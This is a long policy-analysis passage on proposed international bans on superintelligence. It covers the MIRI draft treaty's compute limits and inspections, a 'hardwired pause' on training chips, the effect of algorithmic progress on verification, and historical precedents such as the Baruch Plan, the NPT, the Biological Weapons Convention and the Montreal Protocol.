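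LeCun thinks it is too early to ban superintelligence, because he doubts that today's language models are a route to it. A ban on jet engines in 1920 would have been premature in the same way. Frank Whittle didn't patent his design until 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so legislators would have been guessing at what they were banning. They would also have given up cheap long-distance travel to prevent accidents that engineers later learned to make very rare.

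Scher and colleagues give two replies. First, governments have banned a weapon before armies used it, in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Second, waiting is dangerous because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Governments could stop a risky training run by controlling large clusters of chips, but once the model existed, they would have to control everyone who could run it. Engineers were also able to study the wreckage of early jets and build better ones, but if the first uncontrolled superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

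The laser precedent is weaker than it looks. It covers one type of weapon with no civilian use, and it left companies free to develop every other kind of laser. The MIRI draft would forbid training runs that companies already carry out for commercial reasons. A ban on superintelligence alone would be a closer match, and LeCun's analogy is a much weaker objection to it. A ban on jet engines would have affected nobody in 1920, and if superintelligence is decades away, a ban on it would likewise restrict almost nothing for decades.

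His doubts about language models raise a more serious problem for the MIRI draft than the analogy does. If superintelligence requires a new method, limiting computing power would restrict today's useful models and might miss the dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues concede that other methods would probably need far less computing power and that their agreement would not hold up well if one succeeded. They try to address this by also restricting research, which makes the treaty broader and harder for any government to accept.

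The main question is therefore how close superintelligence is and whether current methods will lead to it. Only a minority of leading researchers share LeCun's view that the danger is small, but being unsure would be enough for governments to delay agreeing to a ban.

### Countries that refuse to join

A deal between the United States and China would eventually need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, developers in a third country would catch up with the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all countries to join, some out of fear of superintelligence and others for access to AI chips, which the treaty would deny to non-members. Few governments recognize Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, as a country, but it could accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

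Denying chips to holdouts is probably the strongest part of this, since nearly all advanced chipmaking happens in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. A country that refused to join would have to train on chips it already owned or could smuggle in. As long as frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, most holdouts would be a nuisance rather than a rival. That would change if better methods made it possible to train with far fewer chips.

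Yudkowsky and Soares expect that some governments might continue AI development despite a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for strict monitoring and enforcement, and Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME urged countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The MIRI draft treaty allows this as a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure if there is time for them. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the treaty as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. Other members would agree not to treat such a strike as aggression, but a targeted country that had never signed the treaty would not have agreed to this.

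Scher and colleagues point to past efforts against nuclear programs in Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but that record is discouraging. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, yet 17 months later in Shenzhen, Trump still told Xi that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a Russian data center could start a nuclear war, and so could an American attack on a Chinese one if China broke the treaty.

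A threat of force between the United States and China isn't very believable. A threat to resume the AI race if the other side cheats is more credible. It could deter a government that fears superintelligence and so values the other side's restraint, but it would do little to deter one that expects to win the race.

A country could also use force by mistake. The draft would let it act on what it judges to be "credible evidence", and the council would review the attack only afterward. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A government certain that superintelligence meant extinction might accept the risk of bombing a data center that wasn't violating the ban, but the country that owned the data center would not, and its allies might come to its defense.

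## Whether a ban could be verified

Governments would be less likely to bomb the wrong data center, or to reject a treaty for fear of cheating, if they had verification, a way to check what each other is doing. Verification can work for frontier models today, because training one takes an enormous amount of hardware that only a few companies can make. It can't work for small models that someone could train on a single computer, so the fourth step in the case against a ban, that AI can't be verified, is right about those. Verification could also stop working for frontier models within a decade, and perhaps much sooner, if researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less hardware.

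### What inspectors would look for

OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 specialized chips to train GPT-6 Astra, at a Texas data center larger than Central Park. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, gave this estimate in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Anyone training a similar model in secret would have to hide the building and its power supply, or convince inspectors that the chips were being used for something legal.

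The most obvious way to hide banned training would be to call it inference, which means running a finished model to answer people's questions. A ban could allow inference on existing models, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster for training than for inference. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that a data center could serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the work that the operator had declared. If they still weren't satisfied, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler rule for a temporary pause. Companies would use all their computing power for inference, so inspectors would not need to decide which training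 runs were acceptable.

According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, inspectors would concentrate on training because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on just a few. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty draft, therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Who can make the chips

The supply chain for AI chips has several bottlenecks. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines, and each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. TSMC uses the machines to make around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* explains that the processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other factories then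 package the processor and memory together.

Memory and packaging plants are probably the best places to count AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video. Inspectors at a processor plant would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger number of phone and computer chips, while nearly everything at an advanced packaging plant would be relevant.

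A country could try to build a secret supply chain, but that would be slow. Even experienced companies take years to build new manufacturing capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

China is the main exception. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, can make AI chips with an older type of lithography machine, though many of the chips are defective. In November 2026, Washington said data centers would need a US license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). A treaty would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as at TSMC and its suppliers. Export controls may make the Chinese inspections more important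 over time, because they give Chinese companies a reason to build a supply chain that the West can't cut off.

### Limits and inspections in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets limits on the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed only with monitoring and approval |
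| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to hand over its code, training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also grant exceptions to the limits for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

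The $10^{24}$ limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that much compute to train, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues don't think those models were dangerous, but they want a wide margin for error. A low limit also gives more warning of cheating. The forum post *AI breakout time* argues that better models speed up work on their successors, so a cheater who starts from a higher limit needs less time to reach dangerous capabilities.

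To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips were. Under the draft, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips within 120 days and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

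A country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The treaty's council would have to approve it, so the consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The other country could still use its satellites and spies to look for the site.

How well this would work depends on the size of the cluster that someone is hiding. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed, which is about $10^{15}$ operations per second. With $N$ chips, a run of $C$ operations then takes

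$$t \approx \frac{C}{N \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds}$$

The table combines this formula with their estimates of how easily inspectors could find clusters of different sizes. The times for large clusters are too short, because chips spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows.

| H100s | Could inspectors find the cluster? | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP |
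|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Possibly difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Inspectors could not reliably enforce the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit. A hidden data center with 1,000 chips would exceed it in 12 days, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find one. They would have a much better chance of catching a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which takes months even with 10,000 chips. For now, missing the smaller runs doesn't matter much, because a model trained with slightly more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would probably be no more dangerous than models anyone can already download, but it would matter a great deal if someone could build a dangerous model with that amount of compute.

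### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes changing the chips themselves. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint ran in English, summarize what they and their co-authors call a "hardwired pause". It would work in four steps:

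1. Governments stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Inspectors register the existing training chips and check that nobody is using them for training.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead, which restrict the operations that training requires. Some would have a single approved model built into their circuits.
4. As the new chips come into use, governments retire the old ones.

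The three authors think such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus it could last "maybe 10 years". Both estimates assume that the United States and China each want to stop if they can confirm that the other has stopped.

This plan has a big advantage over one that lets companies keep buying training chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause during which computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, it would need less than six, because it would have far more chips. Its rival would have less time to respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring. In the paper's main example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months.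 If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would stay worthwhile for almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making at all. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, and they depend on many assumptions. But a growing stock of chips would help cheaters on almost any assumptions, and a hardwired pause would stop that growth.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning that computing power left unused during an agreement could produce extremely fast progress afterward. A hardwired pause would also reduce this danger, because most of the new chips would be useless for training.

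The MIRI draft would let factories keep making training chips under supervision, although its council could cap annual production. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, acknowledge that this would give less warning of a country breaking the ban than dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild after such a dismantling. They chose the milder approach partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

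The hardwired pause is meant to preserve those benefits by other means. Chips built around a single model already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon comes along. During a pause, such a chip would stay useful for years. But the op-ed concedes that the companies that own the approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. The transition would be the most dangerous period, because the existing training chips would still be in data centers while factories retooled. Fithian admits that the tools for checking those chips are still in development and will take time to become reliable.

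### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Both plans assume that training a dangerous model takes a lot of computing power. Researchers keep reducing the amount. If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a model that needs $C$ today will fit under a limit $L$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/L)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

Take a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today. The table shows when it would fall below each of the MIRI draft's main limits.

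| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Below $10^{24}$ (prohibited above this) | Below $10^{22}$ (unmonitored below this) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (invented, for slower research) | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, based on historical trends. That is the slow end of the range in Barnett's more recent review, which runs from threefold to sixtyfold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would reduce the 4.2 years in the table to 2.4.

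The treaty would not necessarily fail after 4.2 years. A run below $10^{24}$ FLOP would still need approval from both inspectors, who could reject it for using a new method, and the technical staff could lower the limits. Hidden hardware is a harder problem, because each time the computing requirement falls by two-thirds, inspectors have to find clusters a third as large to get the same protection. If the requirement fell to a third of its level each year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years.

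The example also concerns a model that developers can already build, and superintelligence may need far more compute. Nobody knows how much, but if it needed $10^{28}$ FLOP with today's methods, it would not fit under the $10^{24}$ limit for 8.4 years at the threefold rate.

The estimate of a ten-year hardwired pause depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two chips after ten years, and no inspector could find those. If efficiency grows about 1.6-fold a year, the same job would still take roughly 1,000 chips. That is near the limit of what inspectors might find, and by then most training chips would have worn out or been scrapped. A ten-year pause therefore looks plausible only if algorithmic progress slows sharply.

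A pause would slow research somewhat, because researchers need training chips to test their ideas. The MIRI draft would go further by requiring countries to prohibit or control work on more efficient training, faster AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many sites. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if well-known researchers disappeared into a government project.

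I find no reason in their numbers to doubt that such rules would slow progress, but stopping it is another matter.

A few good ideas from a small group could be enough to restart AI development, and an idea is far easier to hide than a data center. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses inspections. Barnett warns that the rules would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves, because inspectors can't interview or count them the way they can human researchers.

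### Missing chips, scattered training and copied models

Inspectors would also have to find nearly all the chips that already exist. The world will have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as now, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That implies about 20 million today. A census that missed 1 percent of chips would leave out 200,000 today, twice as many as OpenAI used for Astra, and two million at the end of 2028.

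Missing chips are useless for a frontier training run unless someone can bring them together and power them, and a site that large is hard to hide. Fithian also says businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities, which creates a record of it. But smuggled chips leave far fewer records, and governments can keep their own purchases secret. Missing chips would be harder for China to detect than for the United States. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, so 100,000 missing chips would be a much smaller share of the American stock than of China's.

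A cheater might not need to put the chips in one place. Two hundred clusters of 16 H100s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year, if they lost no time to slow connections. Under the MIRI draft, machines that work together count as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were connected. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

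Reinforcement learning makes it more practical to train a model across scattered clusters. The model attempts many problems, and developers adjust it to favor whatever worked. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so separate clusters can do much of the work and send back only the results. Reinforcement learning also blurs the difference in data traffic between training and inference, which inspectors would use to recognize training. Caputo (2025) noted early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that the industry's turn toward reasoning models was undermining laws based on the scale of initial training. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning toward its limits, but inspectors would have difficulty detecting it.

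Copied models are harder still to control. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that a country had deleted every copy. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out that a stolen model, like a published one, cannot be recalled. The draft limits further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP, but a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach that in about ten weeks. If a dangerous model were stolen or published, inspectors would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He considered existing models safe enough to leave in use, but he was writing in August 2026, before OpenAI released Astra.

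### Whether governments would let inspectors in

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes "whole-lab inspection", the most intrusive kind of check, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. This would probably be the best way to catch banned research, but it would also show Chinese officials the methods that Washington is trying to keep from China, and show American officials the methods of Chinese companies.

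Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets lost. Military sites would be the hardest to verify. Even a government with no secret AI project would have to prove that to a rival, which could mean opening classified data centers. The MIRI draft allows sensitive facilities to use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. That might persuade generals to accept the treaty, but it would weaken the checks where a government would be most likely to cheat.

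Counting chips requires much less openness than monitoring research, so governments might agree only to chip counts. They could then detect a secret frontier training run in the treaty's early years, but algorithms would keep improving. At the rates Barnett reports, a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today would fit under the treaty's main limit in one to four years.

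## What earlier bans on technologies show

A ban that inspectors could enforce for only a few years might still be worth having, but some people think even that is impossible because, they claim, nobody has ever held back a valuable technology. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development treat this claim almost as a law of nature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is a more careful version. It holds that unless scientific and technological work more or less stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology could provide. If the conjecture is right, a ban could only delay advanced AI.

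Attempts to restrain technologies have sometimes worked. Governments have ended the production of profitable chemicals, and most countries that could have built an atomic bomb never did. But frontier AI may have great military and commercial value and no good substitute, and none of six well-known attempts at restraint stopped all the leading powers from developing a technology like that.

### The atomic bomb

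In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to a new UN commission, saying that governments had to "elect World Peace or World Destruction" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and no country would have been allowed to build a bomb. Punishable offenses included running a dangerous project without a license, as Evatt reported to the Australian government in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. No country could have vetoed a punishment. The United States would have disposed of its bombs only once the controls were working.

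The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Soviet officials objected that the plan would remove their veto, didn't prohibit the bomb at the outset, and would create an authority in which the United States could always count on a majority. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. Neither country gave up anything, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

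One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is its terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the argument that a plan can't look fair to rivals if it locks in one country's lead. A treaty that froze AI while American companies were ahead would put China in a position similar to the Soviet Union's, although the MIRI draft would at least give China a veto. But better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

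The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to work toward disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections, and they received help with civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

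Far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than American leaders had expected. While running for president in 1960, Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). By then, five did. In 1963, he feared that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Nine have it now (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

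Kennedy based his 1963 warning on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which Lavoy (2004) describes in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*. McNamara named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. China and, by most accounts, Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built nuclear weapons.

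The treaty doesn't fully explain this. McNamara's study also covered countries that could build a bomb but had little interest in one. It put Canada a year or two from a first test, for example, but rated its motivation "very low". Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban, so he was partly making a case for arms control. In 1985, American intelligence analysts concluded that developing countries had weaker incentives to build the bomb than analysts had once thought. They also found that the costs had risen and the expected gains had shrunk, partly because the two superpowers had worked together to run the treaty system. The treaty probably made the most difference in countries that were undecided.

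West Germany and Japan also had American protection as a substitute for their own bombs. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European countries now want to supplement that protection with similar arrangements with France and Britain.

The main weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for an AI ban is that it barred only countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The five countries it recognized as nuclear powers still have theirs. A global AI ban would have to stop the United States and China, the countries furthest ahead in AI.

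The treaty is also under strain. In May 2026, its review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November, the body that appoints Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty. American and Israeli strikes had killed the previous leader in February. Iran is still a member, but a government attacked while it belongs to a treaty has an obvious reason to wonder what it gains by staying. An AI treaty that relied on airstrikes for enforcement could lose members for the same reason.

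### Biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its biological weapons program, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

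At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. The program came to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing weapons in case of war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. Western governments got an inside account in October 1989, when the director of a major facility defected to Britain.

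American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about the biological weapons program on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, but still couldn't get it closed. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and denied that it existed, while his military officials habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. Russia denies having biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. A president who signed an AI treaty in good faith might have just as little control over a secret project at home.

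The United States also undermined its own renunciation. From after November 1969 until mid-1971, it used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was secretly continuing its program. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. But without inspections, the Soviet Union had no good way to find out that the messages were false.

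Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge the convention more favorably. It has 188 members, and in 50 years there has been no documented case of one country attacking another with a biological agent. The weapons' limits may partly explain the absence of attacks. The Soviet military's delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which were far more dependable.

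### Genetic engineering, cloning and edited babies

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first would have put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, according to *Trust in Science*, and the second would have used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Although no law backed the request, scientists paused this work in a promising field for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

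Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of risk. Experiments at the lowest level required little more than lab coats and a rule against eating at the bench, while those at the highest required air locks, showers on the way out, and microbes bred to survive only in the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made similar rules a condition of its funding, and private companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH later relaxed many of the rules because the early fears turned out to be greatly overstated. The technology went on to produce human insulin and new vaccines.

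This pause succeeded, but it was short and asked a fairly small group of researchers to wait for rules they would help write. Even so, some scientists disliked making sacrifices for safety. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, Francis Black of Yale told colleagues who hoped to control cancer that "it behooves us to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The 2023 open letter asked AI companies to stop for about as long, but they kept going. Unlike most biologists in 1974, they had investors and paying customers.

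Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries outlawed cloning a person, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the US Congress debated a ban for years without passing one.

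Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants would inherit. Scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban on some uses, and then a large conference. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but nobody stopped him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Scientists around the world condemned him, and no rush of imitators followed.

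The people who complied gave up fairly little. Most of them wanted nothing that cloning offered, and most couples at risk of passing on a serious inherited disease can avoid doing so by having a clinic test their embryos.

### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but the industry, led by the largest producer, DuPont, resisted further limits. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the next year DuPont announced its support for international limits. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed richer members to halving their CFC use over about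 a decade.

DuPont changed sides partly because it was better placed than smaller rivals to develop and sell replacements, and partly because it preferred an international rule to a US law that would not bind its European competitors. It also responded to evidence. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and members later set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every UN member eventually joined. The world has almost entirely stopped making CFCs for the uses the protocol covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Some producers cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists had discovered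 the problem through air samples from distant monitoring stations, without needing to inspect a factory.

Unlike DuPont, which could sell substitutes for CFCs, AI companies have nothing to sell that would do the same job as superintelligence. But they could still sell less capable AI under a ban that covered only superintelligence.

### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares the six cases with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgments about conditions at the time of each restriction.

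| Case | Military value | Commercial value when restricted | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Small, with nuclear power years away | One country with the bomb, a few able to build it | Good only with inspectors on site | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very high | Small for bombs, and nuclear power stayed legal | Five countries with the bomb, perhaps a dozen more able to build it | Fairly good with inspections | An ally's protection |
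| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Limited | None for weapons | Many countries | Poor | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Uncertain | Small then, very large later | A small research field | Poor, though colleagues might hear of it | Safer versions of the experiments |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Very low | Large | A modest number of chemical companies | Good, from air samples | Available within years |
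| Human cloning and edited babies, from 1997 | Very low | Small | Many laboratories and clinics | Poor before a birth | Embryo testing, for most couples |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | High | Very large | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Good for large training runs, but getting worse | Existing and narrower AI, in part |

Frontier AI most resembles the atomic bomb in 1946 in its military value, and the attempt to ban the bomb then failed completely. It is closer to nuclear weapons in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, in the number of actors and the ease of detection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for AI, because both combine legal duties with inspections. The comparison holds as long as AI chips, like the material for a bomb, are hard to make. If dangerous AI came to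 need only a few chips, it would be as hard for inspectors to find as a biological weapons laboratory.

CFCs are the closest earlier case to AI in commercial value, but much more money is at stake in AI. AI's combination of military and commercial value is also new. Nobody was earning much from atomic bombs when governments restricted them, and no army depended on CFCs.

A ban on superintelligence alone looks much more like the bans that worked than a broader ban does. No company sells superintelligence, so banning it would cost little at first, as banning cloning did. Any government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would also see little military value in it.

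However, a ban on superintelligence would have to work better than any of these earlier bans did. The nuclear treaty is considered a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the ban on gene-edited babies remained in place after He Jiankui broke it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for its first 17 years without causing a war. If supporters of an AI ban are right about the danger, a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be catastrophic for everyone, so the ban could not fail even once, at least until researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely.

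### Whether famous bans are typical

One successful ban disproves the claim that restraint never works, but six famous cases are too few to show how likely a seventh is to succeed. Governments seldom attempt a ban they consider hopeless, so a list of attempts probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Some failed bans are also half forgotten. In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but aircraft bombed cities in the First World War. The list may also miss successes, because people who quietly decide not to pursue a technology leave no treaty for historians to study.

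The research group AI Impacts has looked for these quieter cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects examples of people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Katja Grace, one of the group's founders, had argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that preventing anyone from building a machine that might destroy humanity deserves at least as much thought as building a safer one first, which people who fear such machines often propose.

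AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, with estimates of what people gave up:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments that would have to come first.
- Countries that turned against nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
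- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to one million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

If these estimates are even roughly right, people sometimes turn down enormous benefits even without a global treaty. But those benefits were less tempting than their size suggests. Most of the gains from geoengineering would go to other countries, so a government that declined to pay for it wasn't giving up trillions of its own. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal and gas. Vaccine makers ran ordinary trials instead and got their vaccines somewhat later. A country that stopped developing AI while its rival continued would have no comparable fallback.

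These lists also can't show how often restraint works. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of restraint, so it was not counting failures. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a list of about 160 candidates, but he says many need much more analysis. McNamara's list is less biased because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes. Half of his eight countries eventually built the bomb. State Department analysts then did no better at predicting which countries would decide against building it. According to documents edited by William Burr, they were wrong about West Germany and Sweden and more accurate about China and Pakistan. This record gives us reason to distrust confident forecasts that AI development will or won't be restrained.

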